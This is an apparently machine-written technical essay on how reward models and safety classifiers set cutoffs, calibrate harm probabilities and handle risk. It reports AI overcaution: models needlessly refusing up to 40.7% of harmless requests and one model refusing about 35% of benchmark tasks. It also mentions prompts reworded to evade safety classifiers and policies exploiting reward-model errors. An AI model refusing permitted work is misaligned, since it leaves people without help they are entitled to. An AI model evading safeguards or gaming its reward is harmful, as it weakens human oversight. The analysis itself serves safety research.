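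If a harmful answer is nine times as bad as a needless refusal, the cutoff is 1 / (9 + 1) = 0.1. At p = 0.1, answering and refusing both have an expected loss of 0.9. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to Elkan and adds that each case can have its own losses and therefore its own cutoff. For a dangerous dose, a harmful answer might be 99 times as bad as a needless refusal, which gives a cutoff of 0.01, while for a crude joke the two errors might be equally bad, which gives a cutoff of 0.5.

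The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong, even when they rank responses perfectly, so *To do or not to do* (2021) explicitly requires calibrated probabilities. Suppose a classifier gives each response in a group a 0.05 probability of being harmful, but 20% of them are harmful. If releasing a harmful response carries a loss of 9 and refusing a harmless one a loss of 1, the rule releases the whole group, for an average loss of 1.8 per response. Refusing them all would have reduced that to 0.8.

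The right cutoff also depends on how common harm is. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) explains that engineers can adjust a calibrated classifier's cutoff when this rate changes. Suppose half the training examples were harmful but only 1% of real responses are, and harmful and harmless responses each look the same as they did in training. The true odds of harm are then 99 times lower than the classifier's output implies, so the right cutoff on that output rises from 0.1 to 0.92.

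### Why a Bradley-Terry level cannot replace the probability

A sigmoid turns a single Bradley-Terry score into the probability of beating a response that scores zero, but nobody has specified what that response is. Suppose a harmlessness reward model gives two answers to the same prompt scores of 2 and 1. Sigmoid(2 − 1) is 73%, the predicted share of judgments that the first answer is safer than the second. Sigmoid(2) is 88%, the predicted share that it is safer than the unspecified response. Subtracting 4 from every score for that prompt leaves the 73% unchanged but lowers the 88% to 12%.

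Comparisons also look the same whether both responses are safe or both are harmful. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on an early family of open chatbots, reports that both responses were safe in 47% of the pairs in its safety data and both were unsafe in 35%.

### Llama 2's switch

Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and used a cutoff to choose between them during reinforcement learning. The reward for a response was

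- the safety score, if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to draw out unsafe responses or if the safety score was below 0.15;
- the helpfulness score otherwise.

A sigmoid had mapped both scores to values between 0 and 1. Meta then converted the chosen score back to log-odds and standardised it. The cutoff determined which score the policy learned from, not whether the finished chatbot would refuse.

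On Meta's test set, 89% of the responses below the cutoff were unsafe, but the cutoff caught only 55% of all unsafe responses. For every 1,000 unsafe responses, it would miss 450 and wrongly flag about 68 safe ones. If one minus the safety score were a calibrated probability of harm, a cutoff of 0.15 would flag a response only when that probability exceeded 85%. By the cost rule, this is right only if a false alarm is almost six times as bad as a miss. Meta probably didn't believe that. The safety score applied to tagged prompts regardless of the cutoff, so the cutoff only had to catch unsafe responses to other prompts.

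The switch also makes the reward change abruptly. On an untagged prompt, a response with a helpfulness score of 0.9 gets a reward of 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14, and 0.9 if its safety score is 0.16. If its helpfulness score is only 0.05, the same improvement in safety lowers the reward from 0.14 to 0.05.

Meta trained its safety reward model with a Bradley-Terry loss and a second loss for predicting whether labelers had marked each response as safe. Adding the second loss raised the share of unsafe responses caught at a cutoff of 0.5 from 73.0% to 90.4%, but raised accuracy at picking the preferred response only from 63.7% to 64.5%. Some of the gain in detection could come from lower scores overall, which would also flag more safe responses, and *Llama 2* gives no false-alarm rate for this comparison.

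### How Safe RLHF sets the zero

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, made the same kind of label central to their method. Crowdworkers marked each response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The harmlessness data trained a cost model C, in which a higher score means more harm. For a pair in which response a is more harmful than response b, the loss is

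−log sigmoid(C(a) − C(b)) − log sigmoid(s_a · C(a)) − log sigmoid(s_b · C(b)),

where s is +1 for a response labeled harmful and −1 for one labeled safe. The first term is the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss. The other two penalise a harmful response with a negative cost and a safe response with a positive one.

Suppose a is harmful and b is safe, and their costs are 1 and −1. The comparison term is 0.13 and the two label terms add 0.63, for a total of 0.75. Adding an offset of 5 changes the costs to 6 and 4. The offset doesn't affect any comparison, so the comparison term is still 0.13, but the safe response now has a label loss of 4.02, and the total rises to 4.15.

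Dai and colleagues interpret each label as a comparison with an imaginary response that lies exactly on the boundary and costs zero. Under this interpretation, sigmoid(C) is the probability that a crowdworker would call the response harmful. Zero is then the right cutoff only when a miss and a needless refusal are equally bad:

| Cost of a miss relative to a needless refusal | Refuse above this probability | Refuse above this value of C |
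|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 9 to 1 | 0.1 | −2.2 |
| 99 to 1 | 0.01 | −4.6 |

The labels determine some prompts' offsets better than others. If all the responses to a prompt are harmful, the label terms in the loss keep falling as the responses' costs rise together, so only the weights shared across prompts and the end of training stop the rise. The cost model classified 95.6% of responses correctly in the first of three training rounds but only about 85% in the later ones.

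The costs still don't measure how much worse one harmful response is than another. If everyone labels both an insult and instructions for a mass poisoning as harmful, the labels push both costs up in the same way. Comparing the two adds a gap that reflects how consistently people rank them, as with the misspelling and the dangerous dose. The labels and comparisons can also conflict. Suppose 60% of crowdworkers call each of two responses harmful, but 99% agree on which is worse. Fitting the labels alone would give both responses a cost of 0.4, while fitting the comparison alone would put their costs 4.6 apart. With only one cost per response, the model can't fit both exactly, so the fitted costs are a compromise and may not correspond to calibrated probabilities.

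### A limit on the average

Dai and colleagues first wrote the training goal as maximising helpfulness while keeping the cost of every response at or below zero. Reinforcement learning can't easily enforce this, so they limited the average instead:

average cost + d ≤ 0,

where engineers choose d, and a larger d is stricter. Averaging brings back the need for cardinal scores. Nine responses that cost −2 and one that costs 10 average −0.8, which satisfies the constraint with d = 0 although one response is almost certainly harmful. Ten responses that each cost −0.8 have the same average. Yet if sigmoid(C) is the probability of harm, about 21% of the first set would be harmful and 31% of the second. The constraint level therefore doesn't fix how often the policy causes harm.

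After three rounds of training, the share of harmful responses on the team's test prompts fell from 53.1% to 2.5%. Each round also added new labels, and the later rounds added prompts written to break the model, so the drop can't be attributed to the constraint alone. In a narrower test, Dai and colleagues compared their adjustable multiplier with seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100, and none of the fixed weights balanced helpfulness and harmlessness as well. The policy was also less harmless when the cost came from a plain safety classifier instead of the cost model, which suggests that the comparisons provided information the labels didn't.

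Later methods tighten the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that Safe RLHF does not guarantee that the trained model stays within its limit, and adds a test that the model must pass with high probability. *Beyond Average Safety* (2026) uses chance constraints, which limit how often harm exceeds a set level instead of limiting average harm.

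### Letting people reject every answer

Another way to fix the zero is to let labelers reject all the responses to a prompt, as Rho and Lee (2025) do in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*. Rejection gets a score of zero, so a response's score is the log-odds of choosing it over rejecting everything. If people accept a response 80% of the time when it is the only one offered, its score is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.4. A canned refusal can also serve as a reference, but with the reject option, the zero depends on what labelers will tolerate on that prompt. Rho and Lee expect people to be stricter about factual questions than about creative ones.

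This zero loses its meaning if engineers rebalance the dataset, as they often do, so that every outcome is equally common. The response would then appear to win half the time, and its score would fall from 1.4 to 0. Rho and Lee therefore advise against rebalancing.

In experiments on film-review sentiment, ordinary best-of-n returned more than twice as many unacceptable responses with 32 draws as with one. With a perfect reward model, more draws could only help, so errors in the reward model used here presumably caused the increase. Drawing responses in small batches, and returning one only if its score passed a calibrated cutoff, reduced these failures by 70%. However, the labels measure acceptability, and people may accept a harmful answer that does what they asked.

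### Grading harm instead of drawing one line

OpenAI moved away from a single boundary between complying and refusing when it trained GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give an example of the old approach's weakness. The earlier model o3 gave full technical details for igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, then refused a request for the same information in more suspicious wording. Their replacement rewards each response with

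helpfulness × safety.

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. A response gets a safety score of 1 if it fully complies with a written policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for a borderline or minor one. The policy therefore sets a fixed zero point, which preference comparisons don't provide.

Someone still has to decide how much a partial violation lowers the safety grade, and that decision determines how much helpfulness can make up for harm. A detailed answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety of 0.5 earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, less than the 0.5 earned by a perfectly safe outline with a helpfulness of 0.5. If the grader had given the detailed answer a safety score of 0.6, it would have earned 0.54 and scored higher than the outline.

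Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training, one trained to refuse and a new one. Human reviewers judged 90% of the new version's responses safe, against 87% of the other's. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. The team also graded unsafe responses on a four-level scale, from negligible to high, that combines the severity of a harm with its likelihood. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe responses were in the top two levels, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so safety training may explain only part of this gap. The scale is also ordinal, so it doesn't establish how many low-level harms would be as bad as one high-level harm.

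### Classifiers as a second barrier

Developers also use separate classifiers to block requests or responses, regardless of what the policy has learned. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines trained refusals with such classifiers and later detection of misuse, and treats higher-risk accounts more strictly. The stricter treatment fits the cost rule, since the same request is more likely to be harmful from an account with a history of misuse.

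Accurate classifiers are not always well calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, which were among the most accurate guard models tested, gave less reliable probabilities than LLaDA-Guard, which had the lowest average calibration error. Qwen3Guard also made more errors with over 90% confidence. Calibration can be easy to improve when scores vary smoothly. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), dividing a classifier's log-odds by a single constant reduced the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy from 4.3% to 1.5%. But a guard model that reasoned before answering put 99.8% of its scores at 0 or 1, which left almost no room to adjust the cutoff. With false alarms limited to 1%, the model kept about a tenth of its ability to catch harm.

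Many teams choose cutoffs without stating how bad each kind of error is. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) describes two conventions. The first cutoff maximises the sum of the share of harmful examples caught and the share of harmless ones passed. If 1% of real traffic is harmful, this amounts to treating a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless refusal. The second cutoff is the lowest score of any known harmful example. It catches all the known harmful examples, but lets one unusual example determine how many harmless requests the classifier blocks.

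### What misplaced cutoffs cost

*The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested 21 language models and found that they refused between 0.26% and 40.70% of harmless requests. If the models had differed only in their cutoffs, those that refused more harmless requests would have complied with fewer harmful ones, but the two rates were almost uncorrelated (−0.03). Much of the difference must therefore come from how well the models tell harmful requests from harmless ones, which moving a cutoff can't improve.

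Stricter rules can even have drawbacks without benefits. *RefusalBench* (2026), which uses prompts about biological research, found that in one case, tightening a safety policy increased refusals of benign requests but did not improve detection of requests with both legitimate and dangerous uses.

Some developers deliberately accept needless refusals. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in 2026, it described the safeguards as "stricter than would be ideal" and expected them to block some benign requests. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, outside testers found that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and Vals AI reported refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced false alarms but kept what it called a "wider safety margin". We can't tell from the refusal rates alone whether they are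 too high. They would be if missing a harmful request were about as bad as a needless refusal, but they could be reasonable if a miss might help someone build a weapon.

### Cutoffs with a statistical guarantee

Conformal methods choose a cutoff from labeled examples without assuming that the scores are calibrated. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) uses one to decide when a robot should ignore a suggested instruction. Applied to responses, where a higher score means safer, the procedure is:

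1. Collect m harmful examples and score them.
2. Choose α, the largest acceptable chance of releasing a harmful response.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take number k = (m + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the cutoff.
4. Release a new response only if its score is above the cutoff.

With 199 harmful examples and α = 5%, k is 190. If a new harmful response comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It passes only if it lands in the top ten, which has a 5% chance of happening.

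This procedure uses only the order of the scores, so cubing them all would cube the cutoff too and release the same responses. Score offsets that vary by prompt don't break the guarantee either, but they mix safe and harmful responses together in the ranking, so the cutoff has to block more safe ones. The harm labels provide the zero point, and α replaces the explicit judgment of how bad each kind of error is, though a team still has to weigh misses against needless refusals to choose α well.

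Even when its assumptions hold, the guarantee covers only the average over many possible sets of examples, so a particular cutoff can do worse. In an example from *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) with 300 reasoning problems and a target of 6.5%, the expected rate of wrong submissions is at most 6.31%, but the observed rate may exceed the target. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) describes a stricter version that tests candidate cutoffs on labeled data and picks the most permissive one that passes. The risk then stays below α with a chosen probability, such as 95%.

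For a limit of one in a thousand, the four-step procedure needs at least 999 harmful examples. With fewer, the only safe choice is to refuse everything. Collecting that many examples is feasible for insults but much harder for new kinds of severe harm.

The guarantee can also cover severity. *Conformal Arbitrage* (2025) took 3,552 pairs in which the more helpful answer was not the safer one, and limited how much more severe the chosen answer was, on average, than the safer one. The method met every limit tested. But averaging severity treats one answer that is three levels worse as equal to three answers that are each one level worse, and the guarantee doesn't justify that assumption.

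### When the prompts change

All these guarantees assume that new cases resemble the labeled ones. Poolwise's cutoffs accepted very different shares of responses on a new dataset, and the share of inputs that a safety cutoff flags can change even more. *Prompt-Induced Score Variance in Zero-Shot Binary Vision-Language Safety Classification* (2026) set cutoffs meant to wrongly flag 5% of safe inputs. On another dataset, they wrongly flagged between 0.4% and 52.1% of safe inputs, depending on the model. Averaging each model's scores over several wordings of the safety question narrowed the range to 2.6% to 27.0%.

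A conformal cutoff can fail in the same way. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a cutoff for question answering had a risk limit of 10%. Changing the prompt to ask for step-by-step reasoning raised the risk to 20.3%. Recalibrating on the new format lowered it to 6.7%, and a few hundred labeled examples were enough.

Recalibration is harder when people reword their prompts to get past the cutoff. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) trained a classifier to identify ordinary prompts as safe or as one of 13 kinds of risk. Its accuracy fell from 78.5% on ordinary prompts to 59.1% on prompts rewritten to evade safeguards. Engineers can update the cutoff as they label new attacks, but labels are costly during deployment, and attackers can change their wording again before engineers have enough labels.

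## Can reward scores guide choices under risk?

Suppose a coding agent can either fix a bug with a small patch that is sure to work or rewrite the whole module, which may remove many bugs or break the program. Reinforcement learning favours the approach with the higher average reward over many attempts, so the choice depends on how far a successful rewrite scores above the patch and how far one that breaks the program scores below it.

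### What gambles reveal about utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1947 that if a person's preferences between gambles meet four conditions, the person has a utility function and always prefers the gamble with the higher average utility. Only the function's zero and unit are arbitrary. Whitfill and Slocum impose the same four conditions on preferences between models.

We can find a person's utility function by giving the broken program a utility of 0 and the good rewrite a utility of 1, then asking the person to compare getting the patch for certain with a gamble between the other two. If the two options are equally good when the chance of the good rewrite is 90%, the patch has a utility of 0.9. For someone who would accept the gamble at any chance above 50%, the patch has a utility of 0.5. Both people rank the good rewrite above the patch and the patch above the broken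 program, so we can't distinguish them by asking only about guaranteed outcomes.

Choice frequencies alone don't show how someone would choose between gambles either. Suppose both people pick the better of two neighbouring outcomes 73% of the time, as a Bradley-Terry model with scores of 0, 1 and 2 predicts. These scores put the patch halfway between the other two outcomes, which is right for the second person's choices between gambles but wrong for the first's. The scores agree with the utilities that govern gambles if people's errors come from noise of constant size added to those same utilities. Comparisons between guaranteed outcomes can't test whether the same utilities govern both kinds of choice.

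Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, says RLHF relies on the theorem to justify a single reward number, and argues that essentially none of the theorem's conditions hold. People's preferences drift during labeling, depend on framing and are sometimes circular. This is a fair objection to any single utility function. But even for a person who met every condition, reward scores could still rank gambles incorrectly, because labelers aren't ordinarily asked to compare gambles.

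### One set of comparisons, two decisions

Let a safe response score 1 for certain, and let a risky one score 3 or −2 with equal chance. The risky response averages 0.5, so the safe one wins. Replacing every score r by exp(r) keeps all the outcomes in the same order, but the risky response now averages 10.11 against 2.72 and wins easily. Replacing r by −exp(−r) also keeps the order and favours the safe response by more than before:

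| Numbers averaged | Safe response | Risky response | Chance of the good outcome needed for a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 0.5 | 60% |
| exp(r) | 2.72 | 10.11 | 13% |
| −exp(−r) | −0.37 | −3.72 | 96% |

The first of these changes arises naturally, because exp(r) is the strength in the original Bradley-Terry formula. An engineer who averages strengths and one who averages their logarithms use the same fitted model and predict the same choice rates, but they make opposite decisions.

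Reward shaping also changes the policy's attitude to risk. Fu and colleagues' PAR uses sigmoid(score − reference score) as the reward. With a reference score of 0, the safe response earns 0.73 and the risky one averages 0.54. With a reference score of 3, the safe response earns only 0.12 and the risky one averages 0.25. The sigmoid curves upwards below the reference and downwards above it, so the policy seeks risk when its scores are below the reference and avoids risk when they are above it, although nobody asked people about gambles to choose this attitude.

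### Three sources of uncertainty

The gamble above is uncertain because of what happens after the response. Engineers also call a reward uncertain when the reward model may be wrong, or when people disagree about the response. These call for different remedies:

| What is uncertain | Coding example | Would more labels reduce the uncertainty? |
|---|---|---|
| The outcome | The rewrite may break the program | No |
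| The right score | The reward model has seen few rewrites | Yes |
| The person judging | Some users want rewrites and others forbid them | No, unless the labels record who gave them |

When outcomes are uncertain, being cautious means respecting how much risk the affected people would accept. When the right score is uncertain, caution protects against a policy that exploits the reward model's errors. When people disagree, caution gives extra weight to those who like the response least, which is a decision about fairness.

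One spread of scores can't measure disagreement among reward models, disagreement among users, and uncertainty about outcomes. Several reward models trained on the same pooled labels might agree closely about a response that half of all users hate. Their agreement would be weak evidence about what users think, and no evidence about whether a program will run.

### Cautious rules and their scales

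Engineers have several rules for turning a spread of scores into one cautious number. Worst-case optimisation takes the lowest score. A low quantile takes the score that a chosen small share of the scores fall at or below. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the lowest-scoring share, such as the worst 40%. Another rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Suppose ten reward models score two responses to one prompt. Eight give the disputed response 3 and two give it −2, while all ten give the plain response 1. The last column repeats the choice with exp(r) in place of r:

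| Rule | Disputed response | Plain response | Choice using r | Choice using exp(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 1 | Disputed | Disputed |
| Lowest score | −2 | 1 | Plain | Plain |
| 20% quantile | −2 | 1 | Plain | Plain |
| CVaR, worst 40% | 0.5 | 1 | Plain | Disputed |
| Mean − 0.2 × variance | 1.1 | 1 | Disputed | Plain |

The lowest score and the quantile give the same answer after the change because each picks out a single score, and the change preserves the order of the scores. The other rules do arithmetic on the scores, so their answers can change. The mean happens to give the same answer here, but it did not in the earlier gamble.

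Worst-case optimisation and quantiles still depend on the arbitrary zero of each reward model. Eight models scored the disputed response 3 and the plain one 1. If we subtract 10 from all of one such model's scores for this prompt, the lowest scores become −7 for the disputed response and −9 for the plain one, so the worst-case rule picks the disputed response. If we subtract 10 in two such models, the 20% quantile also favours the disputed response. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference response removes these offsets, but the models may still use different units. If training uses a low quantile as the reward, its size matters again, because the algorithm averages it and weighs it against the KL penalty.

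Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of these rules from one formula. They imagine an adversary who may replace the believed distribution of rewards with a worse one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The resulting cautious reward is

−β · ln(average of exp(−r / β)).

The formula approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β nears zero. The disputed response gets 1.78 at β = 10 and −0.42 at β = 1, while the plain response gets 1 at every β. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus variance/(2β).

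The choice depends on the scale of the scores. At β = 3, the disputed response wins by 1.14 to 1, but doubling every score without changing β makes the plain response win by 2 to 0.43. For simplicity, Hahami and colleagues set the adversary's β equal to the weight of the KL penalty in training, though they acknowledge that the two have distinct roles. How far a policy may move from its starting point doesn't determine how wrong the reward model might be.

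They also derive an optimistic version, β · ln(average of exp(r / β)), from a Bayesian argument without the adversary. In this version, uncertainty raises the reward. At β = 1, it ranks responses exactly as averaging exp(r) does, so the order-preserving change in the gamble example makes the choice risk-seeking.

The paper is theoretical and warns about estimation. A variance estimate from five reward models is typically off by about 71%. The normal-curve shortcut can also be far too cautious. At β = 0.1, it gives the disputed response a score of about −20, although no reward model scored that response below −2.

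### Learning a spread from comparisons

Distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose for hidden context, deals with disagreement. Their network predicts a distribution of scores for each response. In one version this is a normal curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the loss when people choose response a over response b is

−log Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²)),

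where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve below z. This is Thurstone's law with independent fluctuations.

The network can learn σ because a disputed response's win rate changes little with the strength of its rival. Suppose a response has a mean of 0 and faces a weak rival at −2 and a strong one at 2, each rival with σ = 1. If the response's own σ is 1, it beats the weak rival 92% of the time and the strong one 8% of the time. If its σ is 5, those rates are 65% and 35%. A response that wins about half its comparisons against both weak and strong rivals therefore gets a wide spread. More data would not make this spread vanish, and the researchers say it doesn't represent uncertainty from limited data.

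The other version gives each response a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. Its loss depends only on how often a score drawn for one response exceeds a score drawn for the other. Replacing scores of 0, 1 and 2 with 0, 1 and 8 would leave the loss unchanged, so the even spacing is a convention, and the mean of the distribution depends on it. Choosing between responses by a low quantile gives the same result whatever the spacing.

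Siththaranjan and colleagues tested both versions on Anthropic's dialogues, in which some labels reward helpfulness and others harmlessness. They mixed the two sets without telling the network which was which. They then took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, each paired with a safe and a harmful response, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher:

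| Reward model | Trained on | Harmful response scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness labels | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness labels | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal curve, mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal curve, 1% quantile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Separate scores, mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Separate scores, 1% quantile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

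Scoring answers by the low quantile cut failures by nearly half compared with the ordinary model trained on both sets, but lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two points. Both versions that predict a distribution did worse than the ordinary model when answers were scored by the mean instead. In one example, a user asked for a Wikipedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful answer had a higher mean than the refusal, but it also had a wider spread because it was both helpful and harmful, so its low quantile was lower.

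The experiment tested only reward models, so it doesn't show how a policy trained on the low quantile would behave. Such a policy could learn to produce harmful responses whose spread the network underestimates. The 1% quantile is also far out in the tail, where the estimate depends on the assumed shape of the distribution and few comparisons can correct that assumption.

A low quantile doesn't recover strength of preference either. In the Pell Grant example, students' choices between the two answers don't show that leaving the grant out does more damage, so training on those choices wouldn't lead the network to give the answer that omits the grant a lower tail.

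### Later methods

The later methods that Hahami and colleagues list mostly refine the spread or find new uses for it. One learns the whole distribution by quantile regression and optimises its lower quantiles. A 2025 method extends the Bradley-Terry likelihood to distributions and penalises the policy for uncertainty. A 2026 method sends cases with uncertain scores to a stronger judge model, which avoids having to choose how much the reward should penalise uncertainty.

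Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, object that a separate spread for each response doesn't record which users made which judgments. Suppose an agent takes two steps, each worth 1 to half the users and 0 to the rest. The totals are 2 and 0 if the same half benefits both times, but everyone gets 1 if the halves take turns. Each step has the same spread in both cases. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues accept that this doesn't matter for judging the risk of a single response.

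Their alternative learns a set of complete reward functions. It goes through the comparisons in random order and discards the candidates that get each one wrong, unless all the remaining candidates do. Different orders favour different candidates, so the set can include a reward function for each group. This keeps each group's ranking in one function but still doesn't put the groups' scores on a common scale.

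*Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) replaces Safe RLHF's limit on average cost with stochastic dominance. At every cost level, the trained policy must exceed that level no more often than a reference policy does. Its average cost is then no higher than the reference policy's, and this stays true under any rescaling, even nonlinear, that preserves the order of the costs, so the true spacing between costs doesn't need to be known. However, many pairs of policies can't be ranked this way. In the earlier example, nine responses cost −2 and one costs 10, while ten others each cost −0.8. The first set exceeds a cost of 5 more often, but the second exceeds −1 more often, so neither dominates.

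The method also lets engineers give more weight to the worst quantiles. The paper reports more harmless responses than Safe RLHF, with competitive helpfulness. Engineers still need a common zero point if they pool costs across prompts.

Outside language models, Hudson, Charlin and Frejinger (2026) use observed choices to learn how preferences vary, then plan against simulated scenarios, in *Contextual Preference Distribution Learning*. In a synthetic ridesharing task, this reduced what they call post-decision surprise by a factor of up to 25 compared with leading risk-averse methods.

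### Do language models choose as if they had utilities?

The best way to test whether utilities fitted to choices can predict attitudes to gambles is to compare the two directly. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison using language models' own choices, not a reward model's predictions of what people would choose.

Researchers described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or an asteroid hitting Earth, and had 23 language models choose between pairs of them. They asked about each pair ten times in each order, then fitted a Thurstone model in which every outcome has its own mean and variance. For GPT-4o, the fitted utilities predicted 92.0% of choices on held-out pairs. The same procedure applied to random answers predicted 50.3%.

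This accuracy supports an ordering, but Mazeika and colleagues note that preferences between guaranteed outcomes establish the order of their utilities and not the distances between them. So they added lotteries, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, fitted a utility to each lottery from the models' choices, and compared it with the average utility of the lottery's outcomes. The difference tended to be smaller in models that scored higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge (correlation −87%). It also shrank in more capable models when they had to estimate the probabilities themselves, such as the chance of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election.

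This is evidence that a scale fitted to choice rates can come closer to describing choices under risk. But a correlation across models doesn't show that the remaining error is small enough to get a close gamble right, or that human annotators' choice rates would pass the same test.

Mazeika and colleagues then derived exchange rates. For each good X, they fitted

utility of N units = a · ln(N) + b,

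and solved for the quantities of two goods with equal utility. By this method, GPT-4o traded roughly ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. A point of indifference depends only on order, so in principle an exchange rate needs no cardinal utility. In practice the fitted curve supplies it, and small errors in the curve grow quickly. If two goods share a slope of 0.5 and their b values differ by 1.15, the exchange rate is exp(1.15 / 0.5), or about 10. Halving the difference lowers it to about 3.2.

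Critics have questioned forcing models to choose between options. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) offered models a neutral answer and found more uniform scores across countries, but the hierarchy of countries returned when the neutral answer was removed. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that they had no preference or that it depended, and they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time. Forcing a choice need not create a false preference, because a model that always answers "A" when indifferent will choose each option equally often if it sees them in both orders. But a slight, consistent lean toward one option becomes a utility difference, which the exchange-rate formula can turn into a large ratio.

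Context changes the relative sizes of models' utilities more than their order. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between 50 outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task. The overall rankings had an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Trhlik and colleagues then set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across contexts was 2.47 times the smallest. Dividing by utilities close to zero may explain some of the most extreme shifts, but it is less likely to explain the median.

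A shift of that size can reverse the choice between a gamble and a sure outcome. If one outcome is worth three times as much as another, an even chance of getting it or nothing has an expected value 1.5 times that of getting the lesser outcome for certain. If a change of context cuts the ratio from 3 to 1.2, the gamble is worth only 0.6 times as much as the sure outcome.

Mazeika and colleagues also acknowledge that their questions don't specify the background state of the world. A model that already treats cancer as cured may assign little value to news of a cure. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) makes the scale explicit by giving every item a utility in dollars and subtracting its price. It concludes that no single set of utilities fits models' answers about both items and priced offers.

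Even consistent answers may not predict what a model does. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option in over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper still reports a gap between those utilities and the models' behaviour. *Do LLMs have desires*, a forum post on similar experiments, explains why the researchers used writing tasks such as persuasive essays and grant abstracts. Telling a model to give its absolute best effort improved its work on these tasks but not its scores on standard mathematics and coding tests, so only the writing tasks could show the effect of an incentive.

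## Can people supply magnitudes directly?

The simplest way to find out how much better one response is than another is to ask people. RLHF teams usually ask only which response is better, because they expect people to be bad at judging how much better it is.

Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly because people gave them much more consistently than absolute scores. They also tested both kinds of label using the simulator's true rewards instead of human judgments. In the robot tasks, learning from comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied widely in size and were hard to predict. In Atari games, where clipping reduced the rewards almost to their signs, neither kind of label was consistently better. Because these labels contained no human error, the test measures how well a network can learn from each kind but not how well people can supply them.

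### Are ratings less reliable than comparisons?

Critics of ratings say they are noisy, differ from person to person and are tiring to give, but the evidence is mixed. In *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judged how human-like computer-generated gestures looked. Reliability across judges was 0.62 for ratings and 0.77 for comparisons, where 1 is perfect. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) found large differences in how people used a five-point scale for aesthetic judgments. Individual averages ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of a person's scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%.

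Ratings did better than comparisons in a study of translation. In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018), 16 people rated 800 translations from 1 to 5 and 14 people compared them in pairs. Agreement between people was low and almost the same for both methods, at 0.23 and 0.24. Standardising each person's ratings, to remove differences in how they used the scale, raised agreement on the ratings to 0.28. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing (0.51 against 0.40), but this difference could be due to chance, and they found comparing only slightly easier. Reward models trained on the standardised ratings also ranked translations better than Bradley-Terry models trained on the comparisons.

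Answers also depend on whether people see the responses together. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), people rated responses either one at a time or in pairs. The rankings from the two methods differed in 58% of 500 comparisons, perhaps because people notice different qualities when they see responses side by side. People who are asked how large a difference is should therefore probably see both responses.

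### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum ask labelers to pick the better of two responses, then enter the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. Dollar amounts have magnitudes that people already understand, unlike points on a rating scale.

The reward model then learns to match its gaps to these amounts. If w is the stated payment, the loss for one pair is

loss = (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − w)².

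Suppose a labeler would pay $0.10 to remove a misspelling and $50 to replace a dangerous dose with a safe one. The loss is lowest when the reward gaps are 0.1 and 50. If two labelers offer $40 and $60 for the same improvement, the best-fitting gap is the average, 50.

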